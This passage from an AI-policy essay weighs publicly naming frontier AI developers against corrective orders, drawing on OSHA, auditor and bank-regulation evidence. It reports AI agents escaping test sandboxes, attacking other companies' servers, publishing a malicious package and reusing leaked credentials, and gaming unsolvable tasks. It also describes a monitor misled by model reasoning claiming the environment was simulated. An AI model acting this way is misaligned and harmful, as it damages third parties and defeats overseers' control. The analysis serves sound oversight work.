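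Gellhorn argues that the force of publicity depends on how strongly the public disapproves of the conduct, how much the company needs a good name, how far the damage spreads beyond the offending activity, and how likely the news is to reach the public. A frontier developer seems exposed on all four counts when its model attacks another company. The failure may happen in an internal test, but customers could cancel unrelated products. A late incident report would probably provoke much less disapproval, even if it concealed something serious.

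However, a regulator that names a company publicly cannot control how much the company loses. In July 1971, a New York man died of botulism after eating Bon Vivant vichyssoise. The FDA warned the public and recalled first that batch and then all the company's products. Bon Vivant filed for bankruptcy within a month, and investigators eventually found only five contaminated cans. The FDA had good reason to issue a warning after a death, and the company's poor records made it hard to tell which cans were safe. Still, the warning destroyed the business, which a fine for five contaminated cans would not have done.

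Yadin accepts that naming can deter too much and that its effects may get out of control. She advises agencies to consider a company's size and how sensitive it is to reputational loss, and to prefer the least harmful tool that works. A large developer attracts more coverage but can pay for lawyers, lobbyists and publicists, while a startup might lose its next round of funding over a minor violation.

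The economic argument itself also has a gap. A large expected loss gives managers a reason to avoid publicity, which they could do by preventing failures, but also by hiding them or spending the money on public relations.

### Condemning the act or branding the company

A company that feels unfairly attacked may fight the regulator instead of fixing the fault. Yadin draws on the criminologist John Braithwaite's work on shaming, which suggests how to reduce this risk. Braithwaite distinguishes shaming that condemns an act but treats the person as able to rejoin the community from shaming that marks the person as bad. He favors the first, which he calls reintegrative, because stigma leaves offenders with little to gain from reform.

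In its press releases, OSHA criticizes both employers' acts and their character. When it says that an employer failed to guard a machine, the employer can respond by fitting a guard. OSHA said of another company that its violations reflected "a workplace that does not prioritize worker safety and health", which is a judgment on its character. California Attorney General Rob Bonta made the same kind of judgment when he blamed the Hugging Face break-in on OpenAI's culture. He may be right, and a bad culture may need repair more than any software does. But a company can prove that it has installed monitoring far more easily than that its values have improved.

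A theory about people may still apply to corporations, because executives decide whether to cooperate, and they can resent an insult even if a company, as Yadin argues, cannot feel shame. The distinction also makes sense financially. If customers will never forgive a developer, fixing the fault wins none of them back, and the developer may as well spend its money on denying the charge.

Another soup recall shows how a publicly named company can recover. A month after the Bon Vivant case, Campbell found botulism toxin in one of its own test cans, told the FDA and recalled 4,799 cans. The recall cost $5 million but did little lasting damage, which Gellhorn attributes largely to the FDA's public praise for how Campbell had handled it. The comparison is imperfect because nobody had died and Campbell's records were reliable. Still, an AI regulator could similarly announce a verified repair as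 prominently as it had announced the failure.

### Lessons for other developers

Michaels directed his press releases mainly at employers that OSHA had not inspected. He hoped they would serve "educational and deterrent purposes for other companies in the same industry and ...", according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020). This argument concerns general deterrence, not whether the named company will fail again.

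Michaels believes that later research proved him right. Edwin Foulke, who led OSHA from 2006 to 2008, told Safety+Health in *'Regulation by Shaming'* that employers certainly dislike the press releases, but too many things affect safety to credit one with a drop in injuries across an area or industry.

There are so few frontier AI developers that rivals would probably hear about a serious failure without an official announcement. They need technical detail, such as how the agents reached the internet and why nobody acted on the alerts, and an anonymous report could provide that. Naming the developer gives rivals a second reason to act, because they fear being named next. It may also tempt them to advertise their superiority instead of checking their own systems. Yadin expects some companies to run campaigns that distance them from a shamed competitor, and treats this as part of how the sanction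 works. Such campaigns help safety only if the advertised difference is real.

### Naming for political ends

Officials can also use publicity against companies they dislike. Gellhorn's most notorious example is the McCarthy era, when officials used press releases and congressional hearings to attack the patriotism of people who had no legal remedy. The Cato Institute accuses OSHA of a milder abuse, appealing to prejudice by pointing out that an employer was foreign. It also notes that the agency's releases became harsher and more frequent under President Obama and less so under President Trump. Because the releases vary this much with elections, they are a poor guide to how dangerous a workplace is.

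AI developers are obvious targets for retaliatory shaming because they lobby over the laws that govern them. An official could name a developer that had opposed a bill and ignore a similar failure at one that had supported it. Yadin replies that agencies must never shame in retaliation and that courts can review it when they do. This is the weakest of her replies, because courts are reluctant to review official publicity. A fixed trigger for publicity would protect developers better. OSHA's $40,000 threshold left officials less room to choose whom to name, although they still decided what penalty to propose and how to word the release.

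Another safeguard would be to name companies only for breaking the law. Packin and Jabotinsky, in *Blacklisting or Banning Technologies That Scare Us*, separate official blacklists that punish illegal conduct from those that express moral disapproval. Limiting AI regulators to naming illegal conduct would make favoritism harder, but it would also remove one of the main attractions of naming, its ability to reach conduct the law has missed. Cortez would restrain official publicity while strengthening agencies' formal powers, so that they needed publicity less.

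## The case for corrective orders

Naming a company gives its managers a reason to prevent the next failure but leaves them to work out how. A failure is likely to recur while its cause remains, and managers who want to avoid a repeat can still repair the wrong thing. For example, OpenAI's repair of early July 2026 failed within days. Public criticism would not have told the leaders in charge what they had missed, but an order to find the cause before restarting the tests might have led them to find it.

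Markets are also unlikely to force a repair when the people a model harms are not the developer's customers. In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database, according to Anthropic. The owners of those systems did not have to be Anthropic customers, so they may have had no subscription to cancel. A corrective order can require a repair even when paying customers do not demand one.

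*Against AI Half Measures*, by Hartzog, Richards and colleagues, argues more broadly against relying on publicity. They consider transparency necessary but call it a half measure, because seeing a fault does not give anyone the power to correct it. They cite ten limits of transparency identified by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, one of which is that the people in charge may not be vulnerable to exposure. An official notice naming a developer does not change that. Hartzog and colleagues favor legal duties, design rules and bans on the most dangerous systems, so their essay supports binding requirements in general more than corrective orders in particular.

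### The Georgetown proposals

*Rebooting Administrative Enforcement for the Information Economy*, a Georgetown University concept paper by Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2026), explains why many existing orders don't address the cause of the harm. US agencies usually settle their cases, and the consent orders tend to require a compliance program, such as a privacy office with regular audits. The company can then point to its new staff and expensive audits while the product that caused the harm stays much the same. Cohen and colleagues suspect that officials avoid more specific demands because they lack the technical expertise or fear that a court will reject those demands.

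Under one proposal, Congress would give agencies express power over the design of products and services, modeled on product recalls. The company would first propose its own remedy, so that the agency could draw on the company's knowledge. The agency could reject that remedy and, if the company could not produce an acceptable one, take the product off the market.

A new Digital Redesign Bureau would supply the expertise that agencies lack. It would help them decide what information to demand, advise them on which changes are feasible and vet companies' proposals. It would have no enforcement power. Companies would also have to record how they turned their policies into working code, and agencies that brought charges would have to trace who was responsible for the failure and what had kept them from preventing it. In OpenAI's case, such a record might have shown earlier that the people handling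 the July alert did not know what another team had seen in May.

The proposals would need some changes for frontier AI. The bureau's experts would include user interface designers, who could help remove a manipulative feature from an app but could not work out why an agent attacked a server. A bureau for AI would need people who can train and test large models. Cohen and colleagues are also inconsistent about whether an agency could order a redesign itself or would have to ask a court for an injunction. This matters because a developer can run many more tests, or release another model, while a court considers the case.

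### How an order works

An order starts with a finding of fault, which sets out what happened and which legal duty the company broke. A settlement can leave this out, because US agencies often let companies settle without admitting or denying the allegations, a practice that Cohen and colleagues want to end. The company then carries out a root-cause analysis, asking why the failure happened until it finds something that, had it been different, would have prevented the failure. The authority sets the required change and a deadline, and someone independent checks the result. The authority closes the order when the company meets a condition written down in advance. If the company misses the deadline or fails the check, it faces a penalty for breach.

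Pipeline regulation provides an example. After the Keystone oil pipeline ruptured in North Dakota in April 2025, the federal pipeline regulator, PHMSA, issued a corrective action order within days, although it had only preliminary findings. The damaged segment, about 45 miles long, had to stay shut until PHMSA authorized a restart in writing, according to E&E News' *Keystone oil pipeline needs fixes after rupture, agency says*. The operator, South Bow, also had to analyze the failed pipe and find the root cause. PHMSA (2026) reviewed the results and determined that a manufacturing defect had caused the rupture. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), PHMSA lifts or suspends such an order once it determines that the facility is no longer hazardous, and until then it can ask the Attorney General to enforce the order in court.

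PHMSA ordered the segment to stay shut before it knew why the pipe had failed. An AI regulator would need a similar power over models and tests, since diagnosing a failure may take months.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to isolate its hacking tests. During one test, AI agents reach the internet and enter another company's server, and staff leave an internal alert unanswered for two days. An authority with the legal power to order repairs could then require the developer to fix both failures.

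| Part of the order | Terms |
|---|---|
| Finding of fault | Agents left a test environment that the developer had promised to isolate, and staff did not act on an alert for two days. |
| Immediate restriction | The developer stops hacking tests of this model, and of any model at least as capable, until the authority approves a restart in writing. |
| Root-cause analysis, due in 30 days | The developer explains how the agents got out, why they tried to and why nobody stopped them. It tests each explanation by changing the suspected cause and running the task again. |
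| Required changes, due in 90 days | The developer verifies isolation before every test, confirms that each task has a legitimate solution, runs a monitor that can end a test and names the staff who must answer alerts. |
| Independent check | The authority picks an assessor. The developer pays the assessor's costs and provides access to the model, logs and staff. |
| Closure | In trials that the assessor designs, no agent gets out in 3,000 runs with the monitor off, and the monitor stops all of 300 staged escapes. |
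| Penalty for breach | The developer pays $1 million for each day it misses a deadline, and the tests stay off. |

The changes an order would require are realistic, because developers have adopted or recommended similar ones. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to verify isolation before every evaluation, confirm that tasks are solvable and run a monitor that can end a test. OpenAI has written clearer rules on who can approve a restart. An order would make such measures binding.

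OpenAI's evidence suggests that checking whether tasks are solvable matters. Before the break-in, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. A root-cause analysis confined to network settings would have missed this.

The closure condition is based on a short calculation. If agents escaped in 0.1% of runs, the chance of seeing no escapes in 3,000 runs would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Seeing none therefore gives the assessor 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.1%. By the same reasoning, a monitor that stops all 300 staged escapes probably misses fewer than 1% of escapes. If both rates were at these limits, about one run in 100,000 would end in an escape that the monitor missed.

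That last figure is probably too optimistic. It assumes that each run is independent, but OpenAI's agents shared their discoveries, so one escape could lead to many. It also assumes that the monitor is no more likely to fail during a real attack than at other times. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. It flagged about 50% when that reasoning was removed. Both versions would have complied with an order that required only "monitoring".

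### When the cause is uncertain

An AI model's behavior may be harder to diagnose than the failure of the Keystone pipe, which investigators could examine under a microscope. The cause may lie in millions of training episodes, and the developer's first explanation may be wrong. In its July 30 account, Anthropic traced its incidents to a setup error that neither it nor its testing partner had noticed, and described them as closer to operational failures than to model misbehavior. By September, after rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence, Anthropic had concluded that recklessness and biased reasoning in the models were also to blame, though it could not find a single root cause. A regulator that relied on the July diagnosis would have closed its order too early.

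A corrective order can be useful even when the cause of a problem is only partly known. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained on deliberately impossible tasks and rewarded for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other, which did slightly worse on safety evaluations but which employees found much more usable. Anthropic now says that removing the impossible tasks was a mistake that probably made the model worse. In a later experiment, a version trained on more of these tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. A regulator could cite this evidence to require the extra training, even without a full explanation of why the model misbehaved.

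A corrective order could also require the developer to justify any release that scored worse on safety than an available alternative. Customers are unlikely to press for this, since they may well prefer the less safe version. The regulator should also be able to reopen the order if the diagnosis changes, as the EU's rules already allow in some cases.

### Checking that a repair works

Checking that a problem has been fixed may be harder than diagnosing it. Anthropic built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident and ran each of its models through it 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Of two newer models, Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In a separate set of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 almost never tried to leave its test environment, while Mythos 5 tried in about 60% of runs. A regulator who saw only the coding results would think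 Anthropic had solved the problem.

Even the more worrying result is hard to interpret. Whenever the newer models acted harmfully, their output first correctly identified the environment as fake, so nobody knows how often they would act harmfully on real systems. The rates are also probably higher than in ordinary use, because the automated tester was designed to provoke bad behavior.

A model can also pass safety tests that miss dangerous behavior. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 training environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, it was more willing than Anthropic's products to escape and attack other systems, but it could look largely normal on broad safety evaluations, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

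An assessor could reduce these problems by writing new scenarios after the developer finishes its repair and keeping them secret, so that the developer cannot train the model to pass them. Some scenarios should be long, some should be impossible to complete, and some should involve many agents, because Anthropic admits that its earlier tests did not cover these conditions adequately. The assessor should also repeat the trials after any major retraining. No set of trials can cover every situation, so when the authority closes an order, it should say that the developer has met a stated standard, not that the model is safe.

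### New models and the regulator's limited knowledge

Four Claude models were involved in Anthropic's incidents, including an early version and an internal research model. An order that covered only a named model could become irrelevant within months. A developer could retire the model, declare the order satisfied and train a successor in the same way. The hypothetical order therefore covers any model at least as capable. OpenAI's own monitoring rule similarly covers every model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol. The authority would have to specify how to measure capability, or the developer could argue that its next model fell outside the order.

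The regulator's lack of knowledge is a more serious objection. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues found in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, written before any US state had passed a frontier AI law, that no federal agency was well placed or well funded enough to audit AI. They also warned that outside auditors may not be independent or accurate, and that rules can demand technology that does not exist. An order to make a model behave reliably well in every situation would be an example, because no developer knows how.

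The recall model partly addresses this objection. A regulator doesn't need to design the repair if it can judge the company's proposal against test results. It still needs enough expertise to recognize a weak test, and access to the evidence. The EU has formally given itself such access, but American officials would mostly have to rely on companies to share the evidence voluntarily.

Preparing for an independent check can also uncover incidents that a developer missed. Anthropic's first search missed some transcripts that contained its fourth break-in, and it found them in August while gathering material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. Anthropic had agreed to let METR see transcripts from outside the incident period and speak to employees about confidential matters. The first agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree. An order could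 give an assessor the same access for as long as the work required.

### Orders on process and orders to stop

When nobody can specify how to repair a model, a regulator can order changes to how the developer builds, tests and releases it. The order would still apply to the developer's next model, and an inspector could check much of it from records. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement-learning environments for about a month while it reviewed the environments. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks and rewards for cheating, and it required each repaired environment to pass a new review before being used in training again. A regulator could order a similar freeze and set the conditions for ending it.

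Process orders risk producing the compliance programs that Cohen and colleagues criticize. Hartzog and colleagues make the same complaint about audits and assessments, which companies have often reduced to box-checking. Anthropic's review had this weakness even without a regulator to satisfy, because staff sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments as false alarms. An order should therefore require a test of whether the process works. The assessor could plant faulty environments among the real ones and count how many the reviewers catch.

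Containment can prevent harm without changing the model's tendencies. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated, but it also wants its models to behave well when isolation fails. A corrective order might require containment within days and changes to training over several months.

If neither the cause nor the repair is clear, the regulator can restrict the model or withdraw it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did something similar when it barred Goldman Sachs from launching new consumer credit cards after finding that the Apple Card had inadequate protections. A restriction can also be narrow. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. A regulator could allow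 a model to operate only under those conditions until the developer repairs it.

Stopping a model has drawbacks, though. Withdrawing a popular one would hurt customers who had done nothing wrong, and it would achieve little if anyone could already download the weights. Banning hacking tests could make the public less safe, because developers use those tests to learn what a model can do before they release it. A sensible order would stop both the tests and the release, and let the tests resume first, in an environment that the assessor had tried to break out of.

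## The case for ordering repairs first and naming firms that fail

Once a regulator has named a developer, the developer may lose customers and staff whether or not it repairs the fault. If the regulator orders the repair privately and publishes the name only if the repair fails, managers can still avoid that loss by making the ordered repair. The threat of publicity also gives them a reason to comply where fines are small.

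The hypothetical developer could prevent a failure by spending $3 million on monitoring and would lose $50 million if named. Suppose the authority orders it to install the monitoring but has only a 10% chance of noticing if it doesn't. Ignoring the order carries an expected loss of $5 million, so the developer does better to spend the $3 million. But if being named would cost it only $2 million, it would save money by ignoring the order even if the authority were certain to notice. Ordering repairs first and naming firms that fail therefore requires a further penalty, such as a daily fine or a ban on more tests, for companies that can live with bad publicity.

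### The enforcement pyramid

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite made the best-known argument for gradual escalation in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. They arrange a regulator's tools in a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, then warnings, civil penalties, criminal penalties, and suspension or revocation of a firm's license at the top. The regulator starts at the base, moves up when a firm refuses to cooperate and moves back down when the firm changes course.

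They reason that many managers want to obey the law and that punishing an honest mistake breeds resentment. Persuasion also takes few resources. It works on reluctant firms mainly because they know harsher measures can follow, so a regulator without severe powers cannot expect much from it. Ordering a repair and then naming the firms that fail is a shorter version of the pyramid that skips persuasion and starts with a binding order.

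The main objection is that firms can exploit a lenient first step. The hypothetical developer can spend $3 million on monitoring before any failure, or accept a 10% chance of having to spend it later under an order. Waiting has an expected cost of $300,000, so the developer waits. Immediate naming would have made waiting cost more than $5 million. The sequence may therefore strengthen specific deterrence but weaken general deterrence, because rivals see that a first failure costs little more than the repair.

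Ayres and Braithwaite answer that the regulator should escalate quickly against a firm that abuses its trust. That deals with firms the regulator has already caught, but not with those that still expect to escape detection. A fine for the original violation could deter those firms too, though in this example it would have to exceed $27 million, far above the caps in California, New York and Illinois. This weakness matters most when a first failure could be catastrophic.

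Some evidence suggests that escalation itself works. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) imposes higher fines on repeat air polluters and can designate them "high priority violators". Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2019) fitted a model of when plants invest in pollution controls to data, and estimated that without escalation both the number of high priority violators and the amount of pollution would rise substantially. Separately, Blundell found that tougher penalties for plants with priority violations produced the largest improvements at plants where compliance probably cost the most. He got similar results when he compared them with plants in nearby southern states. These findings are weak evidence about naming, because fines and closer supervision rose together with the official label.

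### Private criticism of auditors

Auditing has the closest version of this sequence. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation established by Congress, inspects the firms that audit US public companies. It immediately publishes the first part of each inspection report, which covers faults in particular audits. The second part covers faults in the firm's quality controls, the procedures meant to keep all its audits sound. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars the board from publishing its criticisms of those controls unless the firm fails to address them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months.

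The rule was still in force on September 1, 2026, when PCAOB (2026) released previously private criticisms from two of a firm's inspection reports because the firm had not resolved them in time. The 12-month period also remains in staff slides from that summer that discuss a redesign of PCAOB's inspections.

If a firm ignores these criticisms, they become public, but the rule does not itself impose a fine or stop the firm from working, so they are not quite corrective orders. Otherwise, the process resembles the repair orders an AI regulator might issue. The firm diagnoses the problem, proposes changes and submits evidence, and the board decides whether that is enough.

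In 2024 the board made decisions on 101 inspection reports. According to PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025), firms had satisfactorily addressed every criticism in about 66% of them and had fallen short on at least one in the other 34%. Firms submitted an average of two draft responses and received staff comments before the final decision. The one-third failure rate suggests that the board does not approve repairs automatically. It also means many firms did not do enough even with a year's notice, help from the regulator and the prospect of public criticism.

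PCAOB's *Analysis of Satisfactory and Unsatisfactory Remediation Determinations*, a staff review of 34 firms, found that firms were far more likely to satisfy the board on a first criticism than on a repeated one. Those that failed often offered the same training again, or wrote a checklist covering only the parts of an audit that inspectors had mentioned. At one firm, two of the seven partners responsible for reviewing colleagues' audits attended the training. Better repairs addressed a specific cause. A firm that blamed "lack of knowledge" usually bought generic training, while one that found its staff had too little time for planning could change its schedules and staffing. Staff prepared this material for discussion and the board has not adopted it (PCAOB, 2026), but the pattern is believable, and OpenAI's narrow repair of July 2026 fits it.

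*The Economic Consequences of Audit Firms' Quality Control System Deficiencies* compares the board's confidential findings with measures of audit quality. Firms with more deficiencies did worse audits, and so did firms that failed to repair them. This supports the board's focus on firm-wide causes, though firms that neglect repairs may have other weaknesses that explain part of the difference.

The evidence on publicity is mixed. *Disclosure effects of the PCAOB part II reports* covers 158 published sets of criticisms from 2004 to 2012, all of smaller firms the board inspected every three years. Most splits between these firms and their clients happened within a year of publication. Firms with more published deficiencies were also more likely to deregister, which means giving up audits of public companies. But every firm in the sample had failed to repair something, so clients may have been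 leaving weak auditors they would have left anyway.

Large firms seem to have reacted before publication. *No news is bad news* examines what happened to annually inspected firms from 2007 to 2015 once 12 months had passed after each report, the earliest the board could have published its private criticisms. After that date, the firms' fees eventually fell and their clients' financial reporting improved. The board often took another one to four years to publish, so publication cannot have caused the first changes. The cause might have been the threat of publication, the repairs themselves or clients' suspicions. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* cites earlier research in which US auditors lost no significant market share after ordinary unfavorable inspection reports. Auditors often regard adverse findings as differences of professional judgment.

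The repairs most plausibly resulted from a combination of private criticism, repeated inspection and the threat of publicity. All firms with such criticisms face the same rule, so no comparable firms received the criticism without the threat. The 66% success rate therefore does not measure how much the threat adds.

Any such threat depends on a regulator willing to carry it out. In 2011 the board published criticisms of Deloitte, one of the four largest audit firms, and promised in PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms* to do the same to others that failed to take meaningful steps. There are now doubts about its toughness in a related area, its findings of inadequately supported audits. These have fallen so sharply at the four largest firms that CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be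 True?* (2026) puts the odds of such a drop happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. Audits may have improved, or inspectors may have become more lenient. Bramwell's *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (2026) notes that the board reports continued improvement across a broad range of firms, but the board's own findings cannot show whether its standards have slipped.

### Public orders against banks

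US bank regulators had long kept their orders to banks generally secret. A 1989 law, passed after a wave of savings-and-loan failures, required them to publish the orders. Banks were then named when they received their orders, with no private period for repair.

To compare the two periods, Kleymenova and Tomy (2019), in *Regulators’ Disclosure Decisions*, developed a new sampling method to find the secret orders. The published version, *Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2022), reports that after the change regulators issued more orders, acted sooner and relied more on warning signs that the public could also see. These effects were stronger in counties where more people read newspapers, which suggests that regulators were thinking about their own reputations.

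Publication also made regulators' orders longer and more complex, with more boilerplate. This is a drawback if an order is meant to make a firm repair a particular fault. An AI regulator writing for journalists and judges might similarly demand "robust safeguards" when, in a private order, it would have named the faulty monitor.

Chicago Booth's *Teamwork Counts More for Men Than Women*, a research roundup that includes a 2020 draft of the banking study, reports that banks under public orders were 36–45% more likely to fail than banks under the earlier, secret orders. The banks that failed did so nearly nine months sooner. Depositors withdrew money when they learned of the orders. The banks' capital ratios, which measure their cushion against losses, nevertheless improved by about 1% relative to banks without orders.

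Publicity probably explains the withdrawals, because depositors could hardly react to orders they had not heard of. Its role in the failures is less certain. Regulators had changed which banks they targeted and when, and the 1989 law contained other reforms, as Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny* notes. The savings-and-loan crisis was also still unfolding. *Observing Enforcement* examines the crisis and competition as alternative explanations, but a before-and-after comparison of a single national reform cannot rule out everything else that changed. The modest gain in capital could have come from the orders, depositor pressure or both.

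Closing a hopeless bank early can limit the losses, but a run on a bank that could have recovered destroys a useful institution. AI customers cannot usually leave as fast as depositors, but a startup that depends on its next funding round could be similarly vulnerable. A private repair period would give such a company a chance to recover before investors heard about the order.

### The Clean Air Act watch list

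The EPA once kept an internal monthly watch list of facilities with air-pollution problems. In late 2011, the list's existence and the names of facilities on some editions became public. Evans (2016), in *The Clean Air Act Watch List*, could therefore estimate the effect of joining the list separately from the effect of the disclosure.

After a facility first joined the list, the probability that it was in violation fell by 10 to 15 percentage points. The public release reduced that probability by 15 to 23 points. These results concern the listed facilities, so they are directly relevant to specific deterrence.

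A secret list cannot embarrass a facility, so closer scrutiny most likely caused the first drop. Publicity caused the second drop, but perhaps not only by frightening plant managers. States do most of the inspection and enforcement under federal environmental laws, and the EPA rarely uses its formal powers against lax states. Evans and Stafford (2019), in *The Clean Air Act Watch List and federal oversight of state enforcement*, investigated whether the EPA used the list to press states informally to act. If so, publishing it would have embarrassed state officials as well as polluters, and the officials may have pursued the facilities harder in response. Bank regulators behaved similarly once the public could see their orders.

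The watch list is encouraging evidence for adding publicity to supervision, but it was not an order. Listing carried no promise of secrecy in return for a timely repair, so Evans's estimates cannot show whether such a promise would have worked better than publishing the list from the start.

### Deadlines for the developer and the regulator

The auditors' timetable would be far too slow for AI, because a developer could replace the model at fault several times before anyone decided whether to name the developer. In an example from the PCAOB's staff slides, inspectors examine an audit of a company's 2024 accounts during 2025, and the report is dated March 2026. The audit firm then has until March 2027 to make repairs, and staff hope for a decision four to nine months later. Past decisions have come between four months and three years after the deadline.

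An AI rule could use the hypothetical order's deadlines of 30 days for the diagnosis and 90 days for the changes. The authority would also need a deadline for judging the result, perhaps another 30 days. Any immediate restriction on the model or its tests should continue until the authority has judged it, so that a developer gains nothing by submitting its evidence late. The authority could extend the deadline for repairs that may take longer, such as retraining a model, if containment was working and the developer was meeting agreed milestones.

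Publication should follow automatically if the developer misses the deadline or fails the check, so that officials cannot favor some developers over others. Audit firms have 30 days to ask the Securities and Exchange Commission to review an adverse decision, and AI developers should have a similarly short period in which to appeal.

The law should also limit how often a company can use the private period. Auditors can receive the same criticism in successive inspections and get a new 12 months for repair each time. An AI developer should get only one private repair period for each underlying cause. If the same cause led to another failure, the authority would name the developer immediately. It should also immediately name a developer that lied about the first failure or hid evidence, since the purpose of secrecy is to get the problem repaired.

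### A test of the repair

The PCAOB's *Discussion Draft Staff Guidelines for Developing a Satisfactory Remediation Plan* sets out five criteria that staff use to judge repairs. The criteria can be applied to AI fairly easily.

| Criterion | What audit inspectors look for | Possible equivalent for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Change | A meaningful difference from earlier practice | A new control on tests, beyond a reminder to follow the old rules |
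| Relevance | A clear link between the criticism, its root cause and the repair | Experiments in which removing the suspected cause reduces the behavior |
| Design | Mandatory steps that cover the whole problem | Controls that cover every similar test and every model at least as capable |
| Implementation | Adoption within 12 months, or substantial progress on longer work | Controls in use by the deadline, with records from each test |
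| Execution and effectiveness | Evidence that the repair works or can be expected to work | Success in new trials that the developer has not seen |

The last criterion should carry more weight for AI than in auditing. An audit firm can keep criticisms of it private by showing "substantial, good-faith progress", and PCAOB staff treat later inspection results as relevant but not conclusive. A well-designed repair can therefore pass despite some bad results afterwards. That may be reasonable for an accounting firm with thousands of employees to retrain. But if an AI agent escapes again in the assessor's trials, the repair has failed, even if the developer made a sincere effort.

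Naming may still be the wrong response to that failure. A developer that ignored the order deserves to be named, but one that tried every known method may have run into a problem that nobody can yet solve, and naming the developer would not produce a solution. The authority should keep the model restricted in both cases, but name only developers that did not do what they reasonably could.

### Dangers the public must know about at once

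Some facts must be disclosed before a repair is finished. If someone steals a model's weights, or a model's attack is still under way, people may need to protect themselves within hours. For example, the owners of the systems that installed Claude Mythos 5's malicious package needed to know what to remove and which passwords to change. A private repair period should never delay a notice to known victims. If the authority cannot identify all the victims, or if people outside the company can reduce the danger by acting, it should warn the public.

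Such a warning will usually name the developer, but it can describe the danger and explain what to do without a judgment about who was at fault. An AI authority could follow the two-part split in an auditor's inspection report by publishing the basic facts of a serious incident immediately and holding back its criticism of the company's safety practices while the company repairs them.

This split weakens the threat, because a developer whose name is already in the news has less to lose. Privacy would have been worth little to OpenAI once its role in the Hugging Face break-in was public, although an official finding that it had ignored its own alerts could still have done more damage. Conditional secrecy works better for failures that outsiders have not noticed, such as an escape that a developer stops inside its own network. For a failure that is already public, the authority would have to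 rely more on fines and on its power to keep the tests shut down.

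## Does naming make firms safer? Workplaces and pollution

OSHA's press releases provide the best evidence on publicity sanctions. Matthew Johnson, an economist at Duke University, found that a press release about one workplace's violations led similar workplaces nearby to improve substantially. His evidence on the named workplace itself is much weaker, though it matters more for repeat failures. Several pollution programs seem to have improved the firms they exposed, but stricter rules and unreliable figures make it hard to isolate the effect of publicity.

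### How OSHA's threshold created a comparison

Agencies usually name the firms with worse violations, so comparing named firms' later records with those of other firms would confuse the effect of publicity with the effect of having been more dangerous in the first place. Johnson avoided this problem by using OSHA's penalty threshold for press releases. From May 2009, the threshold was $40,000 in seven of OSHA's ten regions and $45,000 in the other three. Johnson told Corporate Crime Reporter that only about 1% of inspections led to fines that large. A factory fined $41,000 probably resembles one fined $39,000, but it was more likely to appear in the local newspaper.

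In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Johnson compared what happened after fines just above and just below the threshold, a method called regression discontinuity. The method would fail if employers could bargain their fines down to just below the threshold, or if inspectors raised the fines of employers they wanted to shame. But OSHA never announced the threshold, and in his 2017 draft Johnson reports no unusual clustering of fines on either side of it. Workplaces on both sides also had similar histories of inspections and violations.

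The regional offices followed the policy only loosely. Some inspectors sent in the details too late to be news, and some smaller cases got a press release because the hazard was unusual. In Johnson's main sample, crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by 24 percentage points. Later inspections found 0.40 fewer violations per visit at workplaces near those fined just above the threshold than at workplaces near those fined just below it. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 adjusts for the many cases in which crossing the threshold made no difference, and gives about 1.7 fewer violations per visit for each press release. That is a 73% drop from the comparison workplaces' average of 2.3.

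### The effect on neighboring workplaces

The 73% figure applies to workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometers of the named one, over the next three years. The effect shrinks with distance. According to the paper's online appendix, violations fell by about 37% within 10 kilometers and 30% within 50 kilometers. In the 2017 draft, Johnson found no effect on workplaces in other sectors at any distance. This pattern makes sense because OSHA sent its press releases to local newspapers and trade publications.

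The size of the effect is uncertain. A rough 95% confidence interval for the closest workplaces runs from 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations, and the upper end is impossible because they averaged only 2.3 to begin with. The direction of the effect is more certain. Johnson found no effect at false thresholds, such as $25,000 and $55,000, or at $40,000 before 2009 in the regions that had not yet adopted that threshold. Most other things that affect safety should affect workplaces on both sides of the threshold equally, which weakens former OSHA head Edwin Foulke's objection that too many things affect safety.

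Violations are only a rough measure of danger, so Johnson also counted the inspections OSHA opened after a death or the hospitalization of at least three workers. In the 2017 draft, groups of workplaces near a facility fined just above the threshold had 0.13 fewer of these inspections over three years. The average was 0.26, so this would be about half as many serious accidents. Such accidents are rare, however, and the confidence interval runs from almost no change to a drop of nearly 100%.

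### One press release and 210 inspections

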